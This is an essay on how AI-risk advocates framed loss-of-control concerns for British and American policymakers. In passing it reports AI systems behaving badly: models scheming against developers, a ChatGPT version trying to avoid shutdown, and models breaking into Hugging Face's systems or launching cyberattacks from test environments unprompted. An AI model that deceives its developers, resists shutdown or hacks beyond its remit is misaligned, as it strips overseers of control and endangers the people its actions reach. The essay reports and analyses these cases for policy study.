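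The scenario follows a fictional American company month by month as it uses AI to speed up its own research. Chinese spies steal one of its models. In late 2027 the company's staff find signs that their newest system is misaligned, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to slow down while a Chinese rival is only months behind. In one ending they carry on, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other they slow down and regain control, which leaves a very small group of people with enormous power.

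In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he worried about such things and had read the paper by Kokotajlo, a recent guest on Douthat's podcast. No lobbyist could have counted on a vice president reading 70 pages, and the paper broke most of the usual rules for a leave-behind. It made no request, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors had decided to forecast first and make recommendations later.

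Several things probably helped "AI 2027" find readers in government. It puts the forum argument into a story, so readers can follow how a system comes to have the wrong goals without learning the term "inner misalignment". The crisis comes while Vance would still be in office, and officials make the important decisions. The story also features Chinese espionage, which Washington already took seriously. Kokotajlo had some of the credibility that Seth Moulton saw in the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement, because he had risked a large sum in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He also had press coverage from the first day, which very few forum authors get. One famous reader isn't enough evidence to tell which of these mattered most, and most long scenarios on the forums never reach a government office.

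The interview also showed the limits of a document that contained no request. When Douthat asked whether the United States might have to pause, Vance answered that China might not pause too, which could leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. In the scenario, the committee reasons in much the same way just before making the decision that leads to extinction.

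## Recasting safety as national security and as a conservative cause

Three months before he discussed "AI 2027" with Ross Douthat, JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that his government would avoid excessive regulation, and that AI would stay free of "ideological bias" and create jobs. Axios quoted his line that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025) also quoted his assurance that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

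"Safety" had been the official word for the advocates' subject since the Bletchley summit. Within four months of Vance's speech, Britain and the United States had both removed it from the names of their AI institutes, and advocates were arguing about whether to stop using it too.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance spoke, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that its scientists would not look into freedom of speech or decide "what counts as bias or discrimination". They would study how AI might help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how it "could undermine human control". A new team would work with the Home Office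 on criminal uses of AI.

Kyle began by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but towards the end he said that losing control of advanced AI, particularly artificial general intelligence (AGI), "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He described the forums' main fear more strongly than the government had in 2023, though he didn't say how likely it was. He also promised that the institute's tests would not be a barrier to the market. That is hard to reconcile with "at all costs", because the obvious response to a model that fails such a test is to stop its developer from releasing it.

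The press release, UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, leaves out this part of the speech. It lists weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns and doesn't mention human control. In it, Kyle says that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, says that it had focused on security from the start. In an interview reported by Brooksl, Kyle said he wanted to be honest with the public about the work the institute was already doing.

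The institute's website did change, however. *The AI Security era has begun*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, quotes Politico's list of the changes. The institute had deleted references to "unequal outcomes" and to harm to individual welfare, and had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience". Ten days after the speech, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other parts of his department would deal with bias. He repeated his warning that risks might come "from the models themselves", and the institute kept loss of control as a subject.

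Transformer described the new name as mainly an attempt to please President Trump, but still welcomed it. The newsletter argued that governments in 2023 had been under pressure to treat bias and catastrophe as one subject, "AI safety", so Republicans who disliked the focus on bias could reject both, and that the institute could now concentrate on catastrophic and existential risks. It also quoted Hogarth as saying that the institute still took seriously the problem of keeping control of "AGI-like systems".

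### America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation

On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name that contained neither "safety" nor "security". Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had chaired the House task force on AI, had already planned a bill to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" for too long "under the guise of national security". Advocates who hoped that talk of national security would reassure the new administration could see that Lutnick was suspicious of it too.

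According to the statement, CAISI will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Such as" leaves room for loss of control, but "demonstrable" makes it hard to include, for the same reason that Zoe Lofgren's demand for demonstrable risks was a problem for California's SB 1047. CAISI was also to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in AI systems made by America's adversaries. This is close to what people on the forums call a scheming AI, but the statement links the behavior to foreign influence, while they worry that a model might deceive its own developers in any country.

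| | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Subjects ruled out | Bias and freedom of speech | None by name |
| New or more prominent work | Criminal misuse | Helping industry deal with government, assessing foreign AI, opposing "burdensome" foreign rules |
| Loss of control | In Kyle's speech and letter, but not in the press release | Not on the list of tasks |

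Americans disagreed about how much had changed. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) argues that the focus moved from reducing long-term risks to competing with other countries. The original institute had set out to work with foreign governments on reducing risk, whereas CAISI was to protect American companies from foreign regulation.

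Both descriptions fit the statement, since CAISI would still test models, but for new reasons. Carson also had a motive for stressing continuity. In February the administration had been planning to dismiss many of the institute's staff. He wanted Congress to give CAISI enough money and authority to do its job, and calling the change a defeat for safety would not have helped him get that.

### "Not worth wasting time debating nomenclature"

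The Center for AI Policy, the group with the model bill, commented on the British change the day Kyle announced it. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), it said American policymakers could copy the new name if they liked, since it was "not worth wasting time debating nomenclature". The group cared more that the American institute keep studying both the misuse of AI and faults in the systems themselves.

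English speakers tend to use "security" when they fear an attacker and "safety" when a thing might fail by itself. The center feared that British officials would now study only harms with a clear perpetrator, which it compared to checking who is flying an aircraft but not whether the aircraft is sound. This was a fair reading of the press release, but Kyle said in his speech that the danger might come from the models themselves.

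The word "security" is no more precise than "safety". Specialists interviewed for Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* agreed that AI security means protecting models from hackers, data theft and tampering. Kyle mostly meant protecting the country from people who misuse a model. An advocate who fears misalignment wants to protect people from the model itself. A staffer who supports "AI security" may have only one of these meanings in mind, and measures that secure a data centre do little to prevent misuse or misalignment.

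### Two appeals to conservatives

Some advocates began courting Republicans before Trump won the 2024 election. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, an essay from November 2024, describes months of meetings between AE Studio, a company that works on alignment, and Republican lawmakers, senior staffers and think tank researchers. Few people were doing this work, because more than 98 per cent of the effective altruists and alignment researchers AE Studio had surveyed did not call themselves conservative.

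The company argued that conservatives want to preserve what civilisation has built, and that an AI which disempowered humanity would destroy it. It wanted the government to fund alignment research on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but did not ask for AI companies to slow down or for limits on open-source models. It reasoned that better-aligned systems would also be more useful and would keep America ahead of China. It also argued that an unaligned American AGI would threaten the country's sovereignty as much as a Chinese one. This last argument addresses the weakness Akash Wasil had found in national security arguments, which is that officials who accept the danger may conclude that America should build the technology first.

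According to the essay, Republicans responded well, with some "oh shit, this seems like a big deal" moments, once someone explained basics such as how little developers know about what happens inside their models. Stories of poor security at the leading laboratories and of Chinese theft made the matter seem more urgent. Some listeners then proposed their own remedies, such as more money for the US AI Safety Institute or Pentagon planning for AGI.

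This is encouraging but weak evidence. The essay doesn't give the number of meetings or name anyone who attended, and the request was easy to agree to because it restricted nobody. AE Studio also does the kind of research it wanted the government to fund, as a footnote in the essay acknowledges. Three months later, the new administration was planning to cut the institute that some of these Republicans had wanted to expand.

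One reader replied with a dialogue about two drivers racing towards each other. One driver isn't worried, because he can steer and has always turned away in time. His friend answers that each driver gains by turning slightly later than the other, until neither has time to turn. The reader accepted that alignment research might improve the steering, but suggested that a race would use up the benefit.

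At the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025, Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist and a conservative, called for a worldwide end to the development of superintelligence and a campaign to make building it shameful. About 1,200 people had registered, including many who worked for the administration. Miller told them that superintelligence would ruin five things they cared about: the survival of the species, education, work, marriage and religion. He began with extinction and said that his own P(doom) was well over 50 per cent. But he had found that many people thought extinction too speculative or too distant, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He predicted that students would stop learning, families would live on welfare, people would prefer artificial partners to real ones, and engineers would treat their creation as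 a god.

Geoffrey Miller said his talk went well. He got many good questions, conservative media followed up, and a contributor to Steve Bannon's programme *War Room* interviewed him. Some effective altruists were pleased too. But one wondered whether he shared his audience's fear of atheism and genetic engineering, and thought it would be disrespectful and manipulative to pretend he did. Miller replied that he had been an atheist for decades, now considered himself agnostic and did not oppose modest genetic selection. He did object to transhumanists who would welcome machines replacing humanity.

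He was very direct about AI, but the reader complained that he had been less direct about himself. Tailoring the argument so closely to one audience also had a drawback. Few Democrats would welcome his comparison of AI systems to immigrants who take jobs and don't assimilate, and most bills need votes from both parties.

AE Studio and Geoffrey Miller both made "conservative" appeals, but AE Studio wanted America to lead the race to AGI with better alignment, while Miller wanted everyone to stop racing. A legislator who heard such an appeal would still have to ask what the advocate wanted the government to do.

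### Leicht's objection to renaming

Three days after the Munich speech, Anton Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that a new name would achieve nothing unless the agenda changed too. In 2023, he wrote, politicians knew that they didn't understand AI and were grateful to experts who could explain it, which let those experts add their own warnings. By 2025 politicians believed they understood AI, and many Republicans thought of "AI safety" as regulation from the Biden years. Their aides could also find out with one search which side an expert had taken over SB 1047.

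Leicht imagined an advocate called Saulus, head of AI safety, who returns to Congress as Paulus, head of AI security. The names refer to the biblical Saul, who persecuted Christians until his conversion and was later known as Paul. Paulus still warns about loss of control and still wants limits on open-source models. Someone soon asks him how AI security differs from AI safety, and he can't admit that he changed the name because Republicans prefer it. Leicht thought a new name could help signal a new agenda, but only if advocates changed the agenda first. He asked which of their 2023 proposals they were willing to give up, and found very little discussion of the question. Many advocates also worried about an arms race with China, so they fit poorly in a camp that wanted to win one.

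A reader who largely agreed with Leicht suggested what Paulus might say. The reader distinguished safety, which concerns harm "we" might do to others, from security, which concerns harm others might do to "us". On this view, an AI system that could escape human control is itself a potential adversary, so it belongs among the threats a state defends against. This argument keeps the advocates' main claim and gives national security officials a reason to accept it. Others didn't want to adjust at all. In the discussion of *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This*, a forum post responding to Leicht, one commenter accepted that "how do we prevent AI from killing us?" might be an unsexy way to put it, but said it was still what they cared about.

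Leicht's objection is convincing when an advocate changes the label and hopes nobody will notice the rest. It applies less well to Kyle, who said openly which subject he was dropping and which he was adding. It also leaves out that some people avoided the word "safety" because it had come to cover hurt feelings and biased software as well as extinction, and an advocate who drops an ambiguous word isn't necessarily hiding anything.

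Leicht also warned against "poisoned wins", successes that would tie the movement to unpopular causes. His examples included supporting broad state AI laws and allying with workers who feared for their jobs or with environmentalists who opposed data centres. He thought advocates should save their political capital for more important fights.

### The warning about securitisation

A month later Leicht wrote about a different danger, that the language of security would succeed. Scholars call this securitisation, which *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) defines as framing a technology as a security issue in a way that justifies exceptional treatment. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht used the word for the transfer of decisions about AI from companies and civilian agencies to the national security establishment.

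Leicht was responding to the *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had written with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, which had just won a defence contract. The *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed that the great powers deter each other from building a destabilising superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Leicht thought the three of them and many others were treating securitisation as inevitable on thin evidence. When Trump announced $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, for example, he spoke almost entirely about civilian uses. But if enough influential people predict that the security agencies will take over, others write their proposals to fit that prediction, and the takeover becomes more likely.

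Leicht suspected that the idea tempted safety advocates because Republicans had little appetite for regulating a commercial product but might agree to make a strategic weapon more reliable. He gave five reasons to resist:

- Officials can dismiss outside experts by saying that they haven't seen the secret evidence, and can withhold decisions from the public for the same reason.
- The change is hard to reverse once companies have defence contracts and agencies have budgets.
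- Unequal access to the best AI could cause conflict between countries.
- Secrecy and government control could damage a competitive American industry.
- A military race would encourage everyone to cut corners on safety.

The last point should worry advocates most, because the argument they use to draw attention to a danger could increase that danger. Leicht conceded that real security risks might outweigh these drawbacks, but he wanted people to debate securitisation before it happened.

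### AI Now and the engineers' meaning of safety

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, objected to the national security framing on different grounds. In April 2025, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West accused AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they meant taking terms from safety engineering and weakening their meanings.

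Engineers in the nuclear industry start from a risk threshold, the greatest risk that society will accept. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power, suggested an upper limit for power stations of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of ordinary life. He thought technical experts should estimate the risk but a democratic society should decide how much to accept. Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. For the most critical equipment, "safe enough" can mean failing no more than once in 10,000 times it is needed.

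According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies keep the term "safety case" but leave out the threshold for acceptable risk. One company's version is meant to show that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without saying what counts as a catastrophe or how small the chance must be. Companies and the British institute test general capabilities, such as what a model knows about biology, instead of testing a system for a specific job. Aviation authorities, by contrast, don't certify a "generic" vehicle. An army that puts such a model into a targeting system because China might do so first gets equipment that would have failed Cold War standards.

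Vance had contrasted hand-wringing about safety with building "reliable power plants". Khlaaf and Myers West pointed out that power plants are reliable because engineers worry about safety. They blamed the AI safety camp for making his mistake possible, since it had attached the word "safety" to speculation about what goals machines might have.

Part of the charge is unfair. The claim that proponents of AI safety were working to speed up the use of AI in defence may be true of companies with military contracts, but not of the Center for AI Policy. The center wanted developers of advanced systems to obtain permits and had complained that officials were neglecting faults in the aircraft. The old methods also depend on knowing what a system is for and how often its parts fail, and nobody can measure how often a superintelligence escapes.

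The thresholds might not help AI companies, though. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, which implies an average risk of about one in a hundred per person per year, a hundred times Starr's upper limit. Andrew Ng's hypothetical estimate of 1 in 10,000,000 over a century is far below that limit. A regulator who adopted Starr's limit would still have to decide which estimate to believe, but would not have to argue about whether a 10 per cent risk was acceptable.

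### The Republican revolt over state AI laws

The first test of these arguments came in the summer of 2025, when Republican leaders in Congress put a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI into Trump's main budget bill. The ban would probably have blocked California's SB 53. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how Republicans helped defeat the ban. Angela Paxton, a state senator in Texas, had just helped pass a law to protect children from AI and didn't want Congress to undo it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill in the House without knowing about the ban, called it a violation of states' rights. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, wrote congressional leaders a letter that 16 other governors signed.

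Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years, but it collapsed after Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. The Senate then voted 99 to one to remove the ban. The margin overstates the opposition, because by then everyone had realised that the ban would not pass. Mark Beall, now of the AI Policy Network, still called it the worst defeat he could remember for the technology industry.

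AE Studio had said that the cause needed genuine conservatives, and now it had them. They talked about children, jobs, the rights of states and, in some cases, God, but few talked about national security. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit called the Alliance for Secure AI, thought that the main issue for evangelicals was "man's place in the cosmos". Geoffrey Miller chose much the same subjects for his talk that September. He did not cause the revolt, but he seems to have judged the audience well.

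The vote also counts against Leicht's advice on poisoned wins. The winning side was the sort of mixed alliance he had warned against, with trade unions and left-wing Democrats alongside religious conservatives. Advocates who stayed out to protect their reputation would have had no part in preserving state AI laws. But he was right that the administration would not be won over so easily. In 2026 it was still pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop their own AI bills.

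The revolt is weak evidence that its supporters feared losing control of AI. A senator could vote to let Texas protect children from chatbots without believing that AI would ever resist its makers. According to Woolf, the sceptics' concerns fell into "two big buckets", immediate harms and existential ones, and most of the new state laws dealt with the first.

### The White House after Mythos

The Trump administration changed course in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that officials considered it a national security risk. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the White House was discussing a formal government review of new models before their release. Trump had revoked a Biden order with a similar aim on the first day of his second term, and David Sacks, then his AI adviser, had complained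 of a "doomer industrial complex". Now the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from 50 companies to about 120. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models.

Nothing in this account suggests that better phrasing by advocates caused the change. Officials could see what Mythos did, and it gave them a specific harm to prevent, which Ted Lieu had asked for in 2024. The people at risk were constituents they already listened to. *Locked Down*, Leicht's essay from the summer of 2026, says that small banks' fears of cyberattacks brought Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent into the argument.

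But the new name may have helped preserve CAISI, the office that would test the companies' models. In 2025 a former Commerce official had told Axios that an administration "allergic" to the word "safety" would lose sight of what the most powerful models could do. The administration kept an office that could examine them, under a name it accepted. It is impossible to know whether it would have closed an "AI Safety Institute", but the case gives some support to Carson, who had chosen to welcome CAISI, and to the Center for AI Policy, which had advised against fighting over names. Leicht had been thinking about how to persuade politicians, which is a different problem from keeping an office open until they change their minds.

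Policy then concentrated on cybersecurity. *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in June officials considered letting CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, use Mythos to search federal networks for flaws. Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that had the National Security Agency define which models fell within the security agencies' remit. Companies would "voluntarily" show new models to the government before release. Leicht thought the voluntary part meant little, because the government had already used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 model off the market for a time, and no sensible company would now release a frontier model without asking.

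In March 2025 Leicht argued that securitisation was not inevitable. By the summer of 2026 he expected it to happen and thought people should try to limit the damage. He wanted civilian agencies such as CAISI to stay involved, Congress to pass a law soon, and independent organisations to become better at testing models than the intelligence agencies are. He also saw a possible alliance between safety advocates and people who want AI to develop faster, because neither group trusts security officials to decide alone.

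### What happened to loss of control

Britain's AI Safety Institute continued to cover loss of control after it was renamed the AI Security Institute. Its first grant programme under the new name offered researchers up to £200,000 for work that included ways to "ensure oversight and control" of highly capable systems, according to the UK Government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, and its mission statement refers to "the risks posed by advanced AI" without using the word "safety" or "security". Its scientists can therefore study a model that resists its developers without having to present it as a weapon someone could use.

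In the United States the subject mostly dropped out of official language in 2025, and the measures that followed Mythos were meant to prevent misuse. Limiting a model to 50 companies makes it harder for criminals to get, but does nothing about a model that misbehaves on its developer's own computers. A review before release also comes too late for that, unless the reviewers ask what the model did during training and testing. The measures are sensible precautions, and they give advocates who asked only for "AI security" what they requested.

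Loss of control became a subject again in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone telling them to. According to Leicht, Anthropic's models had also launched cyberattacks from inside the British institute's test environments. A security agency could treat these incidents as cyberattacks, which it knew how to investigate, even though no foreign government or criminal had ordered them. So a policy built around cybersecurity can cover a loss of control only if it looks like hacking. It would not obviously cover a model that deceives its developers about its goals but doesn't break into any systems.

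METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that advocates trusted, investigated what went wrong at OpenAI. Leicht feared that an intelligence agency would conduct the next investigation, and that advocates who came to the White House to discuss a new model's dangers would find everyone in the Situation Room.

Signs of this had already appeared. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration and the companies were preparing secret safety measures, and that members of Congress had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. When the White House announced an accord with the industry on 29 September, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Two weeks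 later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration still hadn't published its framework for frontier models and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Advocates therefore could not check whether the framework dealt with models that act against their developers, or only with people who misuse models.

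## ControlAI's briefings to British parliamentarians

In the autumn of 2024, when many advocates were looking for milder language, the campaign group ControlAI began asking British parliamentarians to sign a statement about human extinction. Leticia García Martínez, who led the work, knew nobody in Parliament. She wrote to members offering a 45-minute briefing and kept writing until they answered. She says that nobody got angry and that some thanked her for persisting.

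García Martínez has described the briefings twice. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) covers the period up to mid-May 2025, and her later account brings the count up to February 2026.

| | Up to mid-May 2025 | Up to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings | Over 70 parliamentarians | 140 first briefings, 126 of them with parliamentarians |
| Meetings with staff only | 8 | 14 |
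| MPs | Just over a third | 42% |
| Members of the House of Lords | About a third | 35% |
| Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures | Just under a third | 22% |
| Supporters of the campaign | 1 in 3 of those briefed | Over 100 in total |

In Washington, Akash Wasil had mostly met junior staff, who then had to retell his argument to their superiors. García Martínez mostly met parliamentarians themselves. Some peers have no staff, and most MPs' employees are busy with constituents' problems. She found that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians knew AI mainly from occasional use of chatbots such as ChatGPT, for example to help with a speech. They were glad to have a chance to ask "silly questions". Several said that technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

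### Names before the claim

To raise the subject of extinction, García Martínez begins with the 2023 extinction statement and hands members its list of signatories. If she simply said that AI could wipe out humanity, they would ask how, and she would have to prove it without any scientific standing of her own. She explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are and points out the heads of the leading AI companies. As they read the list, some members remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She then tells them that the names surprised her too and made her wonder what these people were worried about, which leads into her explanation.

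Some members suspect that the company heads are exaggerating the power of their products to attract investors. García Martínez calls this a fair concern, but replies that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees of AI companies were willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars to do the same. This is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, but sincere people can be wrong, and a member who asks around will find experts such as Andrew Ng who see no plausible path to extinction. The names give a member a reason to listen, but the explanation that follows still has to persuade them.

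She treats loss of control the same way, citing the *International AI Safety Report*, the Singapore Consensus and Peter Kyle's Munich warning that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. The two reports were worded cautiously so that governments could accept them. That made them useful to a much blunter campaign, because a member who doubts an activist may still trust a government report.

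### Removing the forums' jargon, and Whitehall's

García Martínez takes her main rule for explaining things from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of LessWrong's best-known writers, and quotes his essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*. An inferential distance is the number of steps of reasoning between what a listener already accepts and what the speaker wants to show. Yudkowsky observed that people who fail to explain something have usually gone back one step when they needed to go back two or more. This is the reason for leaving LessWrong's vocabulary out of a briefing.

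The claim that some AI models scheme illustrates the rule. Scheming means secretly pursuing a goal the model's developers did not intend. Someone who hears this without preparation may imagine a conscious or evil machine, so García Martínez recommends first explaining how developers make a model. They feed huge amounts of data into a neural network, which learns from the patterns, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Inspecting the network afterwards reveals little about how it works. Even without feelings, such a system may correctly infer that the strategy its developer intended is not the best one for its own long-term goal. After this explanation, she brings in evidence such as a paper and two-minute video by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, or an article in *The Times* about a version of ChatGPT that tried to avoid being shut down.

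Her list of confusing words includes "AGI", "machine learning", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking". She wants advocates to replace them with descriptions wherever possible. Instead of "jailbreaking", for example, an advocate could talk about tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules.

The inclusion of "frontier" is surprising, because policy specialists had adopted it as an improvement on the forums' terms and it suits civil servants. But eighteen months after the Bletchley summit, she still expected it to confuse members of the British Parliament, who may never have heard it. The statement that ControlAI asked members to support refers instead to "the most powerful AI systems". It keeps the word "superintelligent" without defining it, so signatories may have had quite different machines in mind.

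Members also have to be able to explain why they signed. García Martínez says they can't tell a journalist or a constituent that it was "a compelling pitch from nice people", so she gives them short phrases to repeat. One is "AI is grown, not built", from *The Compendium*, an essay by Connor Leahy of ControlAI and others. The phrase omits that engineers choose the data and the training method, but its main point, that nobody wrote the behaviour into the program, is correct. She supports it with a remark by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that people may now understand 3 per cent of how AI systems work. That figure is a guess, and a member who quotes it should say so.

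She also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft. Engineers must show that a bridge can carry several times the greatest expected load before anyone drives over it, and she asks why AI developers should not have to show that their systems are safe. The comparison is easy to remember, and in a poll that YouGov carried out with ControlAI, 87 per cent of the British public supported requiring such proof before release. But nobody knows how to calculate the safety of a superintelligence as engineers calculate the load on a bridge, so the comparison gives a regulator a reason to wait for proof but no description of what the proof would look like.

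Some objections had nothing to do with vocabulary. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous, because "That is what boards are for!" García Martínez suggests asking such a member whether boards always prevent harm. A staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Plain language can't do much about this, because people judge AI by the version they have used. She has found that real examples of worrying behaviour only partly change their minds.

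Before her first meeting, she expected to need different approaches for Labour and the Conservatives, but she found that a member's background mattered more, such as a degree in computer science or an interest in environmental problems that, like AI, require countries to cooperate. She advises against changing the message to please one party, because members of different parties talk to each other and will notice. Geoffrey Miller, by contrast, had chosen most of his subjects at the National Conservatism Conference to suit one side of American politics.

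### A statement that "nobody" would sign

ControlAI's statement has three short paragraphs. The first reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The second says that specialised AI helps science, medicine and economic growth, but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third calls on Britain to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

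García Martínez recalls that when ControlAI first showed its statement to some MPs and staffers, they all warned her, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." She was discouraged and sometimes believed them. The group kept the word because experts had used it to describe the danger, and she did not want to change their message. More than 100 parliamentarians from across the political spectrum have since signed the statement.

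The sentence they signed is more cautious than the prediction suggests. Supporters of the statement say only that eminent people have called for action on the risk of extinction from AI, which anyone can check, not that AI may cause extinction. An MP who privately thinks the danger is remote could honestly sign the first paragraph. Supporters do make the warning about national security themselves, and they make it without a "may". The request was also modest, since it asked the government to keep a promise it had already made.

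ControlAI's wording for the public is looser. People who sign its petition, *Sign our open statement*, declare that experts "have warned that AI threatens human extinction". The headline on its campaign website, *Superintelligent AI*, attributes to top experts the view that AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety's press release had overstated the 2023 statement in the same way. A parliamentarian who compares the website with the statement may wonder whether ControlAI has overstated other claims too.

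ControlAI wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, but the statement asks only for binding regulation. García Martínez explains that conversations moved on to prohibition as members came to understand the issue. Although the group introduced this request gradually, it was direct about its belief that humanity faces extinction. In her first account, she wrote that anyone who holds this belief is "not doing anyone any favours by concealing that fact", a view Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has also argued for.

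### What the signatures can support

People who knew Parliament predicted that nobody would sign. They were wrong, but a few signatures would have been enough to show that. It is much harder to tell whether the word "extinction" helped, hurt or made no difference.

Members who accepted a briefing had selected themselves. ControlAI wrote to all British lawmakers, and anyone who found the subject ridiculous could ignore the email. About 59 of the 140 briefings (42 per cent) were with MPs or their staff, in a House of Commons with 650 members. The success rate therefore covers only people curious enough to give up 45 minutes, and it would probably be a good deal lower for Parliament as a whole.

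García Martínez also did not report trying another wording for comparison. ControlAI could have shown half the members a version with "catastrophe" in place of "extinction". This would have shown whether the blunter word lost signatures and, if it lost many, the group would have had to decide whether the extra names were worth a weaker sentence. She did experiment with about a fifth of her pitch, often on staffers, who ask more questions than members do and are franker about what they don't understand. But she treated the central message as fixed, and says she would need far more evidence to change an idea she cares deeply about than a minor one. That is a reasonable way to stay honest, but a campaign run this way can't find out how much support it loses by doing so.

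ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, reports that about one in two briefed British lawmakers go on to support the campaign, up from one in three in May 2025 (Miotti, 2026). García Martínez gives several plausible explanations for the rise. Supporters introduced her to colleagues, constituents wrote to their MPs, and AI tools that produced sexualised images of real people made members doubt whether existing law was adequate. The word "extinction" can't explain the rise, because it was in the statement throughout. Some people also joined without any contact from ControlAI. At a rate of one in two, 126 briefings would produce only about 63 supporters unless several members attended the same meeting, so many of the 100 or more supporters probably joined another way.

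Signing the statement was also a weaker commitment than voting for a bill. Members of the devolved legislatures, who accounted for more than a fifth of the briefings, have no vote on laws at Westminster. Peers do, but they never face an election, so they risk less by sounding alarmist. MPs who signed did not have to defy their party on a bill. But they took a public position that others could question them about, which is better evidence than a friendly meeting. García Martínez, like Wasil, distrusts politeness and looks for actions such as introductions or offers to host an event in Parliament.

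Warnings about extinction did much worse with the general public. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, reported a randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about harms from AI. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post on the results, extinction came last with 14 points on an index where environmental harms scored 100 and job losses 58. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of the participants went on to sign a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured more than stated intentions. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also found that existential risk did worst in a test of messages, and they suggest that a story in which everyone dies leaves people feeling powerless because there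 is nobody to rescue. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its funding proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab had acknowledged that results from a controlled setting might not carry over to real campaigns. They may carry over even less to Parliament, where a member can question the speaker for 45 minutes, hears the experts' names first and has the power to act on the problem. The LessWrong post's author wants advocates to lead with harms closer to people's everyday lives, but accepts that warning of extinction worked for ControlAI with parliamentarians and objects only to building a mass movement on that warning.

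The same post cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is some evidence against Ian Bremmer's fear that talk of the end of the world makes every other risk seem trivial, but members of a parliament who worry about both may still struggle to find time to debate both.

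### From a statement to a proposed ban

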